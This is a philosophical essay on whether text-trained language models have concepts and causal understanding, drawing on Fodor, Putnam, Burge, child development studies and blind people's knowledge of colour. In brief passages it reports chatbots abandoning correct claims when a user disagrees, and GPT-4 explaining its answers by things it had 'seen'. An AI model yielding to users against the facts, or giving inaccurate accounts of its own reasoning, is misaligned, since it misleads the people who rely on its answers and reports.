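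A child acquires the concept *bee* by appearance when she looks at some bees and stores their shape, colour and way of moving with a new mental symbol. But anything that looked like a bee, including a good toy, would activate that symbol. Margolis therefore adds that the child believes something hidden makes a thing a bee and causes it to look like one. A child with this belief may call the toy a bee, but will correct herself when she finds a battery inside.

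He cites evidence that children of three or four, and perhaps two, do treat a thing's insides as more important to what it is than its looks, though he admits that the data can be read in other ways. Hearing a name also seems to make children look for things of the same kind. Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson showed two- and three-year-olds sets of pictures, such as a tennis shoe, a high-heeled shoe and a foot. When asked to find another one that was the same as the first picture, the children chose the thing of the same kind no more often than chance. When the experimenters called the first picture "a kind of dax" and asked for another dax, the children chose the thing of the same kind 83% of the time.

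Even someone who accepts Fodor's theory may have to grant that having a concept requires some causal knowledge after all. Suppose a person learns about fever from hot foreheads and shivering. To think about fevers and not just about hot foreheads, she must be ready to stop calling the patient feverish if she learns that he is only hot from a sauna. (Fever may not be a natural kind in the way that gold is, but the same point applies.) This requires her to believe that some hidden condition causes the heat of a fever. That is a causal belief, but a very minimal one, since she could hold it without knowing what the condition was or what would relieve it.

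### Elms and arthritis

A speaker who relies on other people needs even less knowledge. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, because other people could tell the difference and he used the word as they did. He called this a division of linguistic labour.

Margolis quotes Fodor as saying that he *could* tell elms from beeches, by asking a botanist. Similarly, we count as recognising an acid when we test the liquid with litmus paper. On this view, the botanist is part of what links the speaker's thought to elms, so deference is not a special rule about words.

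Putnam's example doesn't quite show that he had the concept of an elm, at least as he used the word "concept". deRosset's notes on the paper quote Putnam's remark that his concept of an elm was "exactly the same as my concept of a beech tree". By "concept" Putnam meant what was in his head, which he argued doesn't determine what a word applies to. People who use the example against step 3 mean whatever allows a person to think about elms in particular. Both uses are reasonable. But if a model's word "elm" applies to elms only in the way that Putnam's did, we have learned very little about what is in the model.

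In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a man who has had arthritis in his ankles for years comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. In McKinsey's retelling, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, a doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. The man doesn't protest that he was using the word in his own way. He "relinquishes his view", according to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind*, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. This suggests that he had a false belief about arthritis all along, and so had the concept, although he was wrong about something that doctors treat as part of the definition.

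Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. There the man's remark might be true, but it would not be about arthritis. Since nothing inside him has changed, Burge concludes that what a person thinks depends partly on how other people use words. McKinsey doubts that the argument shows nearly as much as philosophers on either side have claimed. The case against step 3 doesn't depend on this second half of the story, because it requires only a man who has the concept and is wrong about arthritis.

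Putnam still knew that elms are trees, and presumably that they grow and can be cut down with an axe. The patient knew that arthritis makes people ache. So the examples show that a person can have a concept while missing, or getting wrong, some of the most important facts about the kind, but not that he could have it while knowing nothing about what the kind causes.

### Knowing how to work a zip

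Many people who use the word "zip" correctly cannot explain how a zip works, and realise this only when asked. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as can openers and zips, in terms of how they work. Next, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

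In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain than afterwards. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts and children. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that it may arise partly because people tend to count as known whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. Putnam relied on other people's knowledge of elms in a similar way, but he was aware of doing so.

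A falling score on a seven-point scale shows overconfidence but not necessarily ignorance, since a person could lower her rating and still understand a lot. Some of the fall may also come from how the question is worded. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. People may first rate their ability to use the device, and only later realise that the researchers meant its mechanism.

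Knowing how to use a thing is causal knowledge too. Someone who knows that pulling the slider up closes the zip and pulling it down opens it knows what happens when she intervenes, even if she has no idea what the slider does to the teeth. So these experiments are good evidence that people have concepts of things whose *mechanisms* they can't explain, but poor evidence that they have concepts of things about which they have no causal knowledge.

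### The parity argument

These examples suggest an argument in defence of language models:

1. People have the concepts of elms, arthritis and zips although they know few of the causal relations involved.
2. We should hold models and people to the same standard.
3. So we can't deny that a model has a concept just because it is ignorant of the causal relations.

The argument seems sound, though limited. Any current chatbot can give better advice than Putnam could on telling elms from beeches. If he could still think about elms, it would be odd to say that a chatbot can't because it knows too little about trees.

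This conclusion removes one objection to saying that a model has a concept, but the model might still lack the concept for some other reason, such as having no suitable link to the world. The people in the examples are also ignorant of only some causal relations. Putnam couldn't tell two kinds of tree apart, but he had learned about many other causes and effects from everyday activities such as climbing stairs and boiling water. A sceptic about text-trained systems doubts that they understand *any* causal relations, and the examples don't show that a thinker that ignorant could have concepts.

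The argument also has a drawback for defenders of models. It lowers the standard for having a concept so that people who know very little can meet it. A model that meets that standard has therefore shown no more causal understanding than the standard requires.

### A link through other people's words

Fevers affect a text-only model indirectly. A patient's temperature rises, a doctor measures it and writes "39.4, shivering", and the model processes the note. Fodor accepted that a person's concept can be linked to elms through a botanist, so he would have little reason to object to a link just because it runs through words. The link doesn't have to be perfect either, because people also make mistakes about fevers.

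It is harder to tell whether the model's internal state is about fevers or about the words. If doctors stopped writing about fevers, fevers would no longer affect the model. If fevers disappeared but people kept writing about them, as they do about dragons, the model would still respond to the word. So the model's link to fevers seems to depend on its link to words. The state would then be about talk of fever, by the same rule that kept *cat* from being about crumpled bags.

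This argument can't be quite right, because a similar one would show that nobody thinks about cats. We see cats only through patterns of light, and a hologram that produced the same patterns would also make us think of a cat. But we would stop thinking "cat" once we learned about the hologram, just as Putnam would stop relying on a botanist who turned out to be drunk. In both cases, the person treats the light or the botanist's word as evidence and stops relying on it when it turns out to be unreliable.

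A model that reads "39.4" and marks "fever", but withdraws the mark on reading that the thermometer had been lying on a radiator, treats the number as evidence of a fever and not as the fever itself. This is the best reason to say that its state is about fevers. But passing this test requires the causal knowledge that radiators raise readings without raising body temperatures. If a model must pass it to have the concept, then having the concept includes a little causal understanding, and correct marks on ordinary notes are not enough to show that a model has the concept.

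A model might have learned about fever by any of Margolis's three routes: the medical theory from textbooks, a description of how fever typically appears, or little more than how people use the word. All three could produce the same marks, but only the first would give the model much knowledge of what causes fevers.

### Whether deference needs an intention

Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to deference to argue that a model's words can refer to real things. One of their examples, retold by Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is about Lucy, who first hears of the mathematician Peano when she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, even though nothing she believes about him is true.

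Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deference requires an intention. Saul Kripke argued that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker she learned it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to talk about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a speaker may need some such intention, but think it could be very slight, perhaps only an intention to take part in a language community, and see no clear argument that models can't have it.

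Hattiangadi and Schoubye think they have one. They accept that the intention can be implicit and could consist in the way a speaker's concepts explain what she says. A person who says "bat" would then mean the animal if her concept of the animal led her to say it. They argue that a language model has nothing that could play this role. It turns each token into a *vector* (a list of numbers) and uses the same vector for "bat" whether the text is about caves or cricket. It has also learned only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens.

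The point about "bat" is true only of the model's first step. In the *transformer* design that most language models use, each later layer recalculates the vector using the surrounding words. By the time the model produces its next word, its state for "bat" in a sentence about caves differs from its state in a sentence about cricket. This removes the reason for saying that the model couldn't have concepts of the animal and the piece of wood, though it doesn't prove that it has them. The point about tokens is an example of the redescription fallacy, because it relies on inferring what a system represents from the task that shaped it.

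Deference may also require less than an intention. Burge's patient deferred to his doctor by accepting the correction, and we can look for the same behaviour in models. Patrick Butlin suggested in 2021 that a system defers if it is disposed to change its use of a word to match expert use. Chatbots accept corrections readily, some of them too readily. A model that gives up a correct claim about arthritis because a user disagrees is deferring to the user rather than to experts. So models can probably defer, but we would have to check that they defer to the right people.

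Even successful deference shows little about whether a model understands causes. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whose view Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss, compare a language model to a photocopier, which produces meaningful pages without intending anything. If a model's sentences had meaning only in that way, the model could produce many true claims about what causes fevers without understanding them.

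### What the system is for

Butlin also argued that what a system represents depends on its function. The function of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to continue text, so it needed to represent only words and the patterns in them. A medical chatbot's function is to diagnose people. To do this well, it has to keep track of whether the user has a rash, so it could represent rashes even if it received only text. GPT-3 could also be used to answer factual questions, and it got 64.3% right on one trivia test. Butlin did not think this use changed its function, because the function that counts is the one that explains why a system came to be as it is.

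Butlin's contrast was reasonable in 2021, but it no longer separates two kinds of system. Today's chatbots are language models that their developers have trained further on human ratings and practical tasks. This training changes the weights, so by his standard it can give a model new functions. The extent varies by concept. When developers train a model to repair software and reward it only if the program then runs, its success depends on the state of the program, so representing bugs as well as the word "bug" would help it succeed. With fever, the reward more often depends on whether a rater liked the answer, and the answer doesn't affect any patient's health.

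A model that clearly represents fever might still represent only what tends to occur with it. That is often enough to suggest a likely diagnosis, but not to advise on treatment. So we may be able to tell from a system's function that it has the concept of fever, but not that it knows what lowers a fever.

The more generous an account of concepts is, the less we learn about causal understanding from the fact that a model has one. Write C for "the model has the concept" and G for "the model grasps the causal relations". Learning that C is true multiplies the odds on G by

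P(C | G) / P(C | not G).

If step 3 were true, a model could not have the concept without grasping its causal relations. The denominator of the fraction would be zero, and having the concept would prove that the model grasps them. But on the accounts of Fodor, Putnam and Burge, many thinkers have a concept and lack most of the causal knowledge. Suppose, for illustration, that every model that grasps the causes of fever has the concept of fever, and so do 80% of the models that don't. The fraction is then 1/0.8, or 1.25. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that a model grasped the causes of fever should raise that to about 56% on learning that it has the concept.

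## Concepts as causal theories, and what words alone can teach

On Fodor's view, a thinker can have a concept while knowing very little about causes. Many developmental psychologists think instead that a child's concept of a kind of thing is a small theory of what makes things of that kind the way they are, and that children revise these theories somewhat as scientists do. If they are right, step 3, from having a concept to grasping its causal relations, holds at least for kinds such as tigers and magnets.

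Psychologists call this the *theory theory*, and Gopnik and Nazzi (2003) give a fairly exact version of it in *Words, kinds and causal powers*. They argue that a person who thinks of some animals as tigers assumes that something about each animal causes its stripes, its growl and its hunting, and that the same thing causes those features in every other tiger. She doesn't need to know what this shared cause is, and Gopnik and Nazzi describe it as "a sort of causal placeholder".

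They suggest that people represent such theories in something like a *Bayes net*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and a set of probabilities for each variable given its causes. In a very simple net for tigers, arrows run from T (being a tiger) to S (having stripes) and to G (growling). Stripes and growls then go together among animals in general, but only because of T. Once we know whether an animal is a tiger, its stripes tell us nothing more about whether it growls:

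P(S and G | T) = P(S | T) × P(G | T).

Someone with this net wouldn't expect painting stripes on a sheep to make it growl, but someone who knew only that stripes and growls go together might.

The account also explains why we generalise so readily within a kind. If several cats are immune to foot-and-mouth disease, we suppose that whatever makes them cats also makes them immune, so we expect the next cat to be immune too. For an animal, the hidden cause is something like its internal structure and parentage, while for a tool it is what the designer wanted it to do.

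Gopnik and Nazzi apply the theory theory to only some of what people know, leaving out grammar, music and mathematics, for example. The theory fits the concept of rust well, because one chemical process produces the colour, the flaking and the weakness of the metal. It doesn't fit the concept of a sunk cost well, since nothing hidden makes a past payment a sunk cost.

### The raccoon that looks like a skunk

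Frank Keil tested whether children think this way by telling them stories in which one thing is changed into another. In one, a raccoon ends up looking like a skunk, and the child has to say which animal it is now. In another, a tyre becomes a shoe. The children were five, seven and nine years old, according to JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments.

Keil published his results in a 1989 book. The youngest children mostly accepted that the raccoon had become a skunk, while the oldest mostly insisted that it was still a raccoon. Age made little difference to their answers about tools and other artefacts. In a teaching version by JoVE, two raters score each answer from 1 to 3. The average for altered artefacts stays near 1.25 at every age, which means the children readily accept the change.

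The older children's answers make sense if they have a causal theory of each kind. Dyeing a raccoon's fur changes an effect of its being a raccoon without changing the cause. Cutting up a tyre to make a shoe does change what kind of thing it is, since something is a shoe largely because somebody made it to be worn.

The five-year-olds pose more of a problem for the theory theory. They could presumably name an ordinary raccoon in a picture book, yet they thought a change of appearance could turn it into a skunk. Perhaps they had no theory of raccoons and used the name correctly without one, or perhaps their theory gave too much weight to looks. Either way, their correct use of "raccoon" in ordinary cases didn't show that they knew what makes an animal a raccoon.

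Any current chatbot would probably say that the animal is still a raccoon. This would be weak evidence of understanding, because psychology textbooks have described the experiment for decades. Asplin (1998) used the same method with invented kinds as well as familiar ones. Someone who knows that members of a species have offspring of the same species can apply this to a newly discovered species. Asplin argued that certain connectionist models, simpler relatives of today's neural networks, couldn't explain this ability. A modern language model can probably draw the inference too, but it could get it right by continuing a familiar pattern, because the statement that animals have young of their own kind is so common in text.

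### Guessing from a name

Children younger than those Keil studied seem to look past appearances when someone gives them a name. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) showed four-year-olds sets of three pictures, such as a tropical fish, a dolphin, and a shark that looked more like the dolphin. The experimenter called the tropical fish and the shark "fish". She said that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and that the dolphin pops above the water to breathe, and asked how the shark breathes.

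Nineteen children answered 20 questions like this, and 68% of their answers followed the name rather than the appearance. Seven of the children (37%) consistently went by the name, and none consistently went by appearance. When another group heard the shark called a "dolphin", so that name and looks agreed, they gave the expected answer 88% of the time. A third group saw only the shark and heard no facts about the other animals. They were right 53% of the time, about what guessing would give.

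That last figure means that the children didn't already know how sharks breathe. They had no theory of gills, only the belief that two things with the same name are likely to be alike in ways they couldn't see. This fits the idea of a causal placeholder, but it is very little causal knowledge. Margolis's account of how we acquire concepts of natural kinds relies on a similar belief.

Children didn't rely on the name for every property. Gelman and Markman asked another group about properties that depend more on a thing's size or texture, such as whether the shark weighs 20 pounds, like the tropical fish, or 100 pounds, like the dolphin. Only 49% of these answers followed the name. Four of the 20 children consistently went by appearance, which was sensible here, but another four consistently went by the name. So some four-year-olds already had an idea of which properties depend on a thing's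 kind, while others didn't.

The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky doubts that names have this special status for young children. In the Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name*, he says that early in development names are "no different from other features". His group showed preschoolers and undergraduates pictures of imaginary creatures such as a "flurp". Many of the adults classified the creatures by name, but the children didn't, and a more noticeable feature could override the name completely.

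This objection is more plausible because Gelman and Markman had the children repeat the names until they got all three right, which may have made the names unusually noticeable. When the researchers replaced one of the matching names with a different word for the same kind, such as "bunny" for "rabbit", 63% of the answers still followed the category. But 57% of the answers also followed it when the children were asked which coloured dot to put on a picture, a question to which the category is irrelevant. The 57% wasn't reliably above chance, though it was only six points below the 63%.

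Whoever is right about children, a language model could learn the rule "same name, same hidden properties" from text alone, since encyclopedias routinely follow it. A model that used only this rule would answer the question about the shark correctly without knowing any more about breathing than the four-year-olds did.

### Blickets

The children in Gelman and Markman's study learned from a name. In *Detecting blickets* (2000), Alison Gopnik and David Sobel tested whether children would also name a thing by what it can do. They built a box that lit up and played music when certain blocks touched it. Each child, aged two, three or four, watched the experimenter put four blocks on the box, one at a time. Two set it off and two didn't. The experimenter then picked up one of the blocks that had worked, called it a "blicket" and asked for the other blicket.

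When the blocks all looked alike, or all looked different, even the two-year-olds tended to choose the other block that had worked. In a harder version, one block looked identical to the blicket but did nothing, while another worked but looked quite different. Gopnik and Nazzi report that three- and four-year-olds chose each of these about equally often. Two-year-olds more often chose the block that looked identical, although they still preferred the block that worked to an unrelated block.

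A learner that only noticed which things occur together might behave the same way, so Gopnik and Sobel added a control. The experimenter held a block above the box and set the box off by pressing its top with his other hand. The block was present each time the music played, but didn't seem to be causing it. In this control, children chose by appearance when it could guide them and at random otherwise.

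Children also used the name to predict what a block would do. The experimenter told the children which two of the four blocks were blickets, showed that one of them set off the box, and asked for another that would. Three- and four-year-olds mostly chose the other blicket, even when a block without the name looked more like the first one.

A hidden helper controlled the box with a switch, so none of the blocks had any power over it. The experiment therefore shows that children connect names with the causal powers they *believe* things have, as the theory theory predicts.

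Children who called the identical twin a blicket often misremembered the demonstration and said that the twin had set off the box. In a follow-up that Gopnik and Nazzi describe, children aged three and a half made this mistake 46% of the time, and those aged four and a half made it 12% of the time. Gopnik and Nazzi conclude that the younger children took looks as a guide to causal powers. If they had cared only about looks, they would have had no reason to misremember what the block did.

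In 78% of trials without names, children of two and a half put together the blocks that had worked. Two-year-olds in a similar experiment showed no such effect. Most two-year-olds can name many things, so children may learn to name things before they link names to causal powers. But the task may also have been too hard for the two-year-olds.

Fodor could have accepted all of these results, because he thought a child's causal beliefs could link her thoughts to blickets without being part of her concept. So the experiments can't settle whether step 3 is true by definition. They do make it less surprising that step 2, from correct use to having the concept, usually works for people, since from about the age of three people tend to learn a thing's name and look for its causal power at the same time.

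### Words that come before their meanings

Sometimes a child learns a word well before she understands it. Susan Carey gives an account of how this can work in her 2009 book *The Origin of Concepts*. The child first learns a group of words and some relations among them, with little idea of what they stand for. The words are placeholders, and she fills in their content later. (Gopnik and Nazzi's placeholder stands for an unknown cause, whereas Carey's is a word whose meaning is still incomplete.)

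Carey's main example is counting. A two-year-old may recite "one, two, three, four, five" like a nursery rhyme, but grab a handful of toys when asked for three. She learns what "one" means, then some months later "two", and then "three". At around four, she notices that each word in the list means one more than the word before it. After that, she can use any number word in the list to say how many toys there are.

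Carey thinks the list alone couldn't have taught the child this. The child could also keep track of up to about three objects at once and judge roughly which of two piles was bigger, and infants can do both before they know any number words. These abilities let the child connect the order of the words to quantities. Lance Rips and others have objected that this still isn't enough, because nothing the child has noticed rules out a list that goes back to "one" after "ten". They therefore think the child must start with more than Carey allows.

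A text-trained system seems to be like a child with an enormous number of placeholders. It has learned how "fever" relates to "infection", "shivering" and "paracetamol", and how each of those relates to thousands of other words. On Carey's account, these relations are part of meaning, so the system has learned part of what the words mean. But a child can fill in a placeholder using something she already understands in another way, whereas a system that began with text has only text to use.

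Carey also distinguishes learning more facts from acquiring new concepts. A child can use the concepts she already has to learn that camels store fat in their humps. To understand why a baby camel has a hump, she needs the idea that parents pass on features through a bodily process, and Carey argued that children don't develop this understanding of biology until they are nearly ten. Other psychologists thought they had found it in preschoolers. *Like father like son* reports four studies of how children explain why a child resembles his parents, and concludes that preschoolers don't understand biological inheritance. Children who say that a puppy will grow up to look like its mother may have learned that this happens without learning why.

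Many people with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, talk fluently and have large vocabularies despite considerable learning difficulties. Johnson (1998), in *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology*, asked them questions about animals and living things. They had learned facts about animals about as well as their vocabularies would suggest, but did much worse on questions that required the biological theory most children develop by about age ten. Johnson discusses whether this makes their concepts "superficial". The results show that a person can speak well about animals and know many facts about them without having the usual theory of how animals work. These people are not a good model of a chatbot, though, because they see, act and understand a great deal about the world.

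### What children start with

In these accounts, children already know a lot before they learn any words. Carey thinks infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and quantities. Gopnik and Nazzi emphasize learning more, but they accept that some causal expectations appear very early and may be innate. For example, infants who watch one object hit another seem to expect the second to move.

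She can also see which block set off the music, and pick it up and try it herself. A language model starts with none of this. Its weights start as random numbers, although its design favours some patterns over others, and it can't try anything out while it learns to predict text.

This is a serious list, but a text-trained system might still have causal theories. One reason is that the people who wrote the text had the early knowledge that the system lacks, and it affected what they wrote. Writers describe balls rolling off tables but hardly ever through them. A learner that has to predict such sentences could pick up something about solid objects that an infant doesn't need to learn.

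The other is that people acquire many of their causal beliefs, such as those about viruses, from words. People born blind can't perceive colour and have learned about it only from words, so we can look at what they know about it to see how much causal theory words can supply.

### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that words could give a blind person facts about colour but not an understanding of it. A blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow, he argued, might call them "yellow" but take the word to describe how they feel.

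In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 people born blind, and groups of sighted people, to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. Participants worked from names on cards, in Braille for the blind participants. The correlation between the blind and sighted groupings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

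Kim and colleagues think that blind people infer what an animal looks like from what sort of animal it is, rather than mainly remembering what sighted people said. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. If blind people had relied mainly on remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people describe the colours of animals in a few words that they largely agree on, and struggle much more to describe shapes.

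This method fails for colour, because a pig and a flamingo are both pink but aren't closely related. The blind participants may have used it anyway. Their colour groups correlated weakly with the animals' evolutionary relatedness (0.21), while the sighted participants' colour groups didn't match it at all.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) later looked at *why* things have their colours in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. They tested 20 people who were born blind and 19 sighted people, in experiments that Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are usually yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet the two groups had very similar expectations about whether two things of the same kind would have the same colour. Both thought two strawberries or two stop signs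 probably would, and two books probably wouldn't.

The participants might have heard people talk about red stop signs, so Kim and colleagues also asked about invented objects. They had people imagine an island with an unknown culture, where they would find green gems called "Enly" that the inhabitants use for power, and yellow devices for spraying chemicals in the home. They then asked how likely the next gem or device was to be the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, which depended on whether the object was natural or artificial and on whether its colour had a use. Nobody could have learned the colour of an Enly before the study, so these answers are better evidence of a theory than the answers about stop signs.

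The blind and sighted participants also explained why particular things have their colours. About half of each group explained the colours of things like stop signs by convention, and about a quarter said that the colour made the thing easier to see. For natural things, roughly a third of each group mentioned a process such as photosynthesis, while about another third said that the thing just is that colour. The two groups shared an understanding of colour and apparently had similar gaps in their knowledge.

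In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), senior researcher Marina Bedny says that talking to people teaches how colour works better than it teaches arbitrary colour facts, a conclusion Locke would have disagreed with. This makes sense because someone who forgets whether stop signs are all the same colour can work it out from what the signs are for, but can't work out from anything else that bananas are yellow.

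### Sixty objects and a language model

If blind people can learn this much about colour from words, a language model might have learned it too. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues compared the two in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025). They asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 trained only on text to estimate how many colours various artefacts have.

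The 60 artefacts came in 30 pairs of similarly shaped objects. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job and either made no difference to the other or got in its way. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers. A separate group of 20 sighted people rated how helpful it was for each object to have many colours.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all estimated more colours for objects whose colours were useful, and the difference was about the same size in all three. Across all the objects, blind participants' estimates tracked the helpfulness ratings about as closely as sighted participants' did, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.84 respectively.

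Hauptman and colleagues then measured agreement in two ways. They first correlated each participant's estimates for all 60 objects with the other party's and averaged the results. Then they looked only at the difference within each pair, such as how many more colours people gave the fairy tale book than the manual.

| Comparison | All 60 objects | Differences within pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sighted with sighted | 0.72 | 0.86 |
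| Blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted | 0.50 | 0.23 (not significant) |

Hauptman and colleagues take the first column to mean that GPT-4 doesn't fully match human performance. In the second column, blind people's differences within pairs correlated significantly with sighted people's, but GPT-4's didn't. They take this to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn about colour in partly different ways.

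Neither conclusion is very secure. The 0.72 and the 0.59 compare each person with the *average* of 40 sighted people, and averaging removes a lot of individual oddities. The 0.50 compares each person with a single model. It would be fairer to ask how well one person agrees with another, and we can work this out roughly from a figure that Hauptman and colleagues give for agreement within each group, Kendall's W. In a group of m people, the average correlation between two members is

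(mW − 1) / (m − 1).

W was 0.54 for the blind participants, which gives about 0.51, and 0.57 for the sighted participants, which gives about 0.55. So GPT-4 agreed with a blind participant about as well as another blind participant did.

The result within pairs is uncertain because there were only 30 pairs. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.55. That range includes the 0.51 between blind and sighted people, so GPT-4 may not differ from blind people on this measure.

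Some of GPT-4's answers were still odd. Its estimate of the number of colours for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its average, whereas the sighted group's estimate was a little below their average and the blind group's was a little above theirs. Perhaps GPT-4's estimate reflected the range of colours that shops sell, while people were imagining one roll.

The model's explanations are hard to interpret. Its explanation for the colourful illustrations in fairy tale books, "to make the stories more engaging", appeals to what the maker wants, much like a blind participant's comment that colours grab a child's attention. But its explanation of its estimate for instruction manuals described most of the ones "I've seen", and a text-only model hasn't seen any. It was repeating the sort of explanation that sighted people give, so we can't take its explanations as a report of how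 it reached its answers.

### Theory without facts, and facts without theory

Blind people and language models seem to have opposite strengths. Half the blind participants in the 2021 study didn't say that bananas are yellow, but they had a good idea of why some things share a colour and others don't. GPT-4 can say that bananas are yellow and, as Hauptman and colleagues note, that aardvarks are brown and axolotls pink. It might estimate the colours of a fairy tale book from thousands of descriptions of similar books, without understanding why anyone would make them colourful.

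So blind people may have a causal theory of colour without knowing many of the facts, and this is well supported, mainly by their answers about invented objects. It is only a possibility that a language model knows the facts but lacks the theory. Hauptman and colleagues say it is still an open question whether language models acquire something like a causal model of colour. Their experiment couldn't have answered it, because all 60 objects were ordinary things that people write about, so remembering and reasoning would have led to similar estimates. For the same reason, the experiment is weaker evidence of a theory in the blind participants than the imaginary island was, since they must have heard of colourful storybooks too.

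Blind people interpret what they are told about colour using other experience. They hear, touch and smell things, and they act on them. So the fact that words can teach a blind person a causal theory of colour doesn't show that words alone could teach a language model one. A blind woman has probably chosen a present for a child, lost a booklet among other booklets and put something where nobody would find it. She already knows that people make things for a purpose and want some things to stand out. When she hears that bright colours attract attention, she can add this to a theory that she built in other ways, which gives her something to fill what Carey calls a placeholder.

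The colour studies therefore show that words can extend a causal theory to something a person has never perceived, but not that words could give a learner its first causal theory. A blind child can also ask why stop signs are red and get an answer, which a model in the first stage of its training can't do.

The model that Hauptman and colleagues tested is also old. It dates from June 2023, so its estimate for the scrapbooking tape is weak evidence about current models. Testing a newer one would raise another problem, because many leading models have learned from images as well as text. If one of them gave perfect estimates, we wouldn't know whether it had learned about colour from words or pictures.

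A better test for a text-only model would use invented objects, as Kim and colleagues did on their island, and would vary what the objects are for. We could describe a small box whose maker wants children to notice it in a shop, and then the same box made by someone who wants it to go unnoticed on a shelf. A model that had only stored facts about boxes would have no basis for changing its estimate about colour, unless it had also learned that certain words about shops and children tend to appear with certain words about colour. To rule that out, we would have to vary the purpose in ways that ordinary descriptions don't, such as by describing a maker whose customers find plain grey things exciting.

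## What it takes to grasp a causal relation

Questions about interventions, such as how the colour of a box would change if its maker had different customers, can test whether a thinker grasps a causal relation. But a thinker with almost no causal knowledge could answer some of them, so we need to define "intervention" more carefully and say which questions are worth asking.

### Interventions

Many scientists and statisticians think that if A causes B, you can change B by changing A in the right way. The philosopher James Woodward worked out what "the right way" has to mean, and philosophers call his view *interventionism*.

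Suppose a nurse wants to know whether high thermometer readings cause fevers. She dips a thermometer in hot tea to make it read high, and then checks whether the patient develops a fever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions that an action like hers must meet to count as an intervention:

1. The tea alone must fix the reading, so that the patient's temperature no longer affects it.
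2. The tea must not affect the fever by a route that bypasses the reading. Drug trials can break this rule when taking a pill makes patients feel better whatever is in it.
3. Nothing that affects the fever by another route may also affect whether she uses the tea. If she dips only the thermometers of patients who look ill, high readings will still go with fevers.
4. Her action must leave the other causes of fever as they were.

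If she meets all four conditions and fevers are no more common than before, then high readings don't cause fevers.

In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed a definition on which A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They held that we get the idea of bringing something about from our own experience of acting. If they are right, a system that has only read text lacks the experience on which causal understanding depends.

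However, free action isn't enough to pick out causes. Someone could watch the air pressure and freely choose to set a barometer's dial to match it. The dial would still correlate with storms, although moving it doesn't cause any. Her choice breaks Woodward's third condition because the air pressure influenced it. His conditions also don't mention people, so the moon can cause the tides although nobody can move it. Even if people first learn about causes by acting, as Menzies and Price thought, the definition of a cause doesn't require every thinker to learn that way.

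The four conditions rely on the idea of a cause, so we can't use them to explain causation to someone who has no grasp of it. They are still useful, because we can use causal relations we already know, such as hot tea heating a thermometer, to find out about others. But a learner that knew of no causal relations couldn't tell a proper intervention from a bad one.

### Seeing a high reading and making one

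The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The lowest, association, covers what we should expect when we observe something. The second covers interventions, and the third covers counterfactuals.

Suppose that 10% of the patients at a clinic have an infection. Of the infected patients, 80% have a fever, and so do 5% of the others. The thermometer reads high exactly when the patient has a fever, unless someone interferes with it, and nothing else affects both infection and fever. The proportion of all patients with a fever is then

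0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125.

A nurse who sees a high reading should conclude that the patient probably has an infection:

P(infection | high reading) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64.

If she produces the high reading by dipping the thermometer in tea, it tells her nothing about the patient, so the probability of an infection stays where it started. Pearl writes *do* for something we set rather than observe:

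P(infection | do(high reading)) = 0.10.

A thinker could know the first of these probabilities and have no idea of the second. It could even have a causal model that is partly backwards. Suppose it believes that infections somehow push up thermometer readings, and that high readings then give people fevers. This fits everything that anyone could observe at the clinic:

| Question | Infection → fever → reading | Infection → reading → fever |
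| --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse sees a high reading. How likely is an infection? | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| The nurse sees a high reading. How likely is a fever? | 1 | 1 |
| The nurse makes the reading high with tea. How likely is an infection? | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The nurse makes the reading high with tea. How likely is a fever? | 0.125 | 1 |
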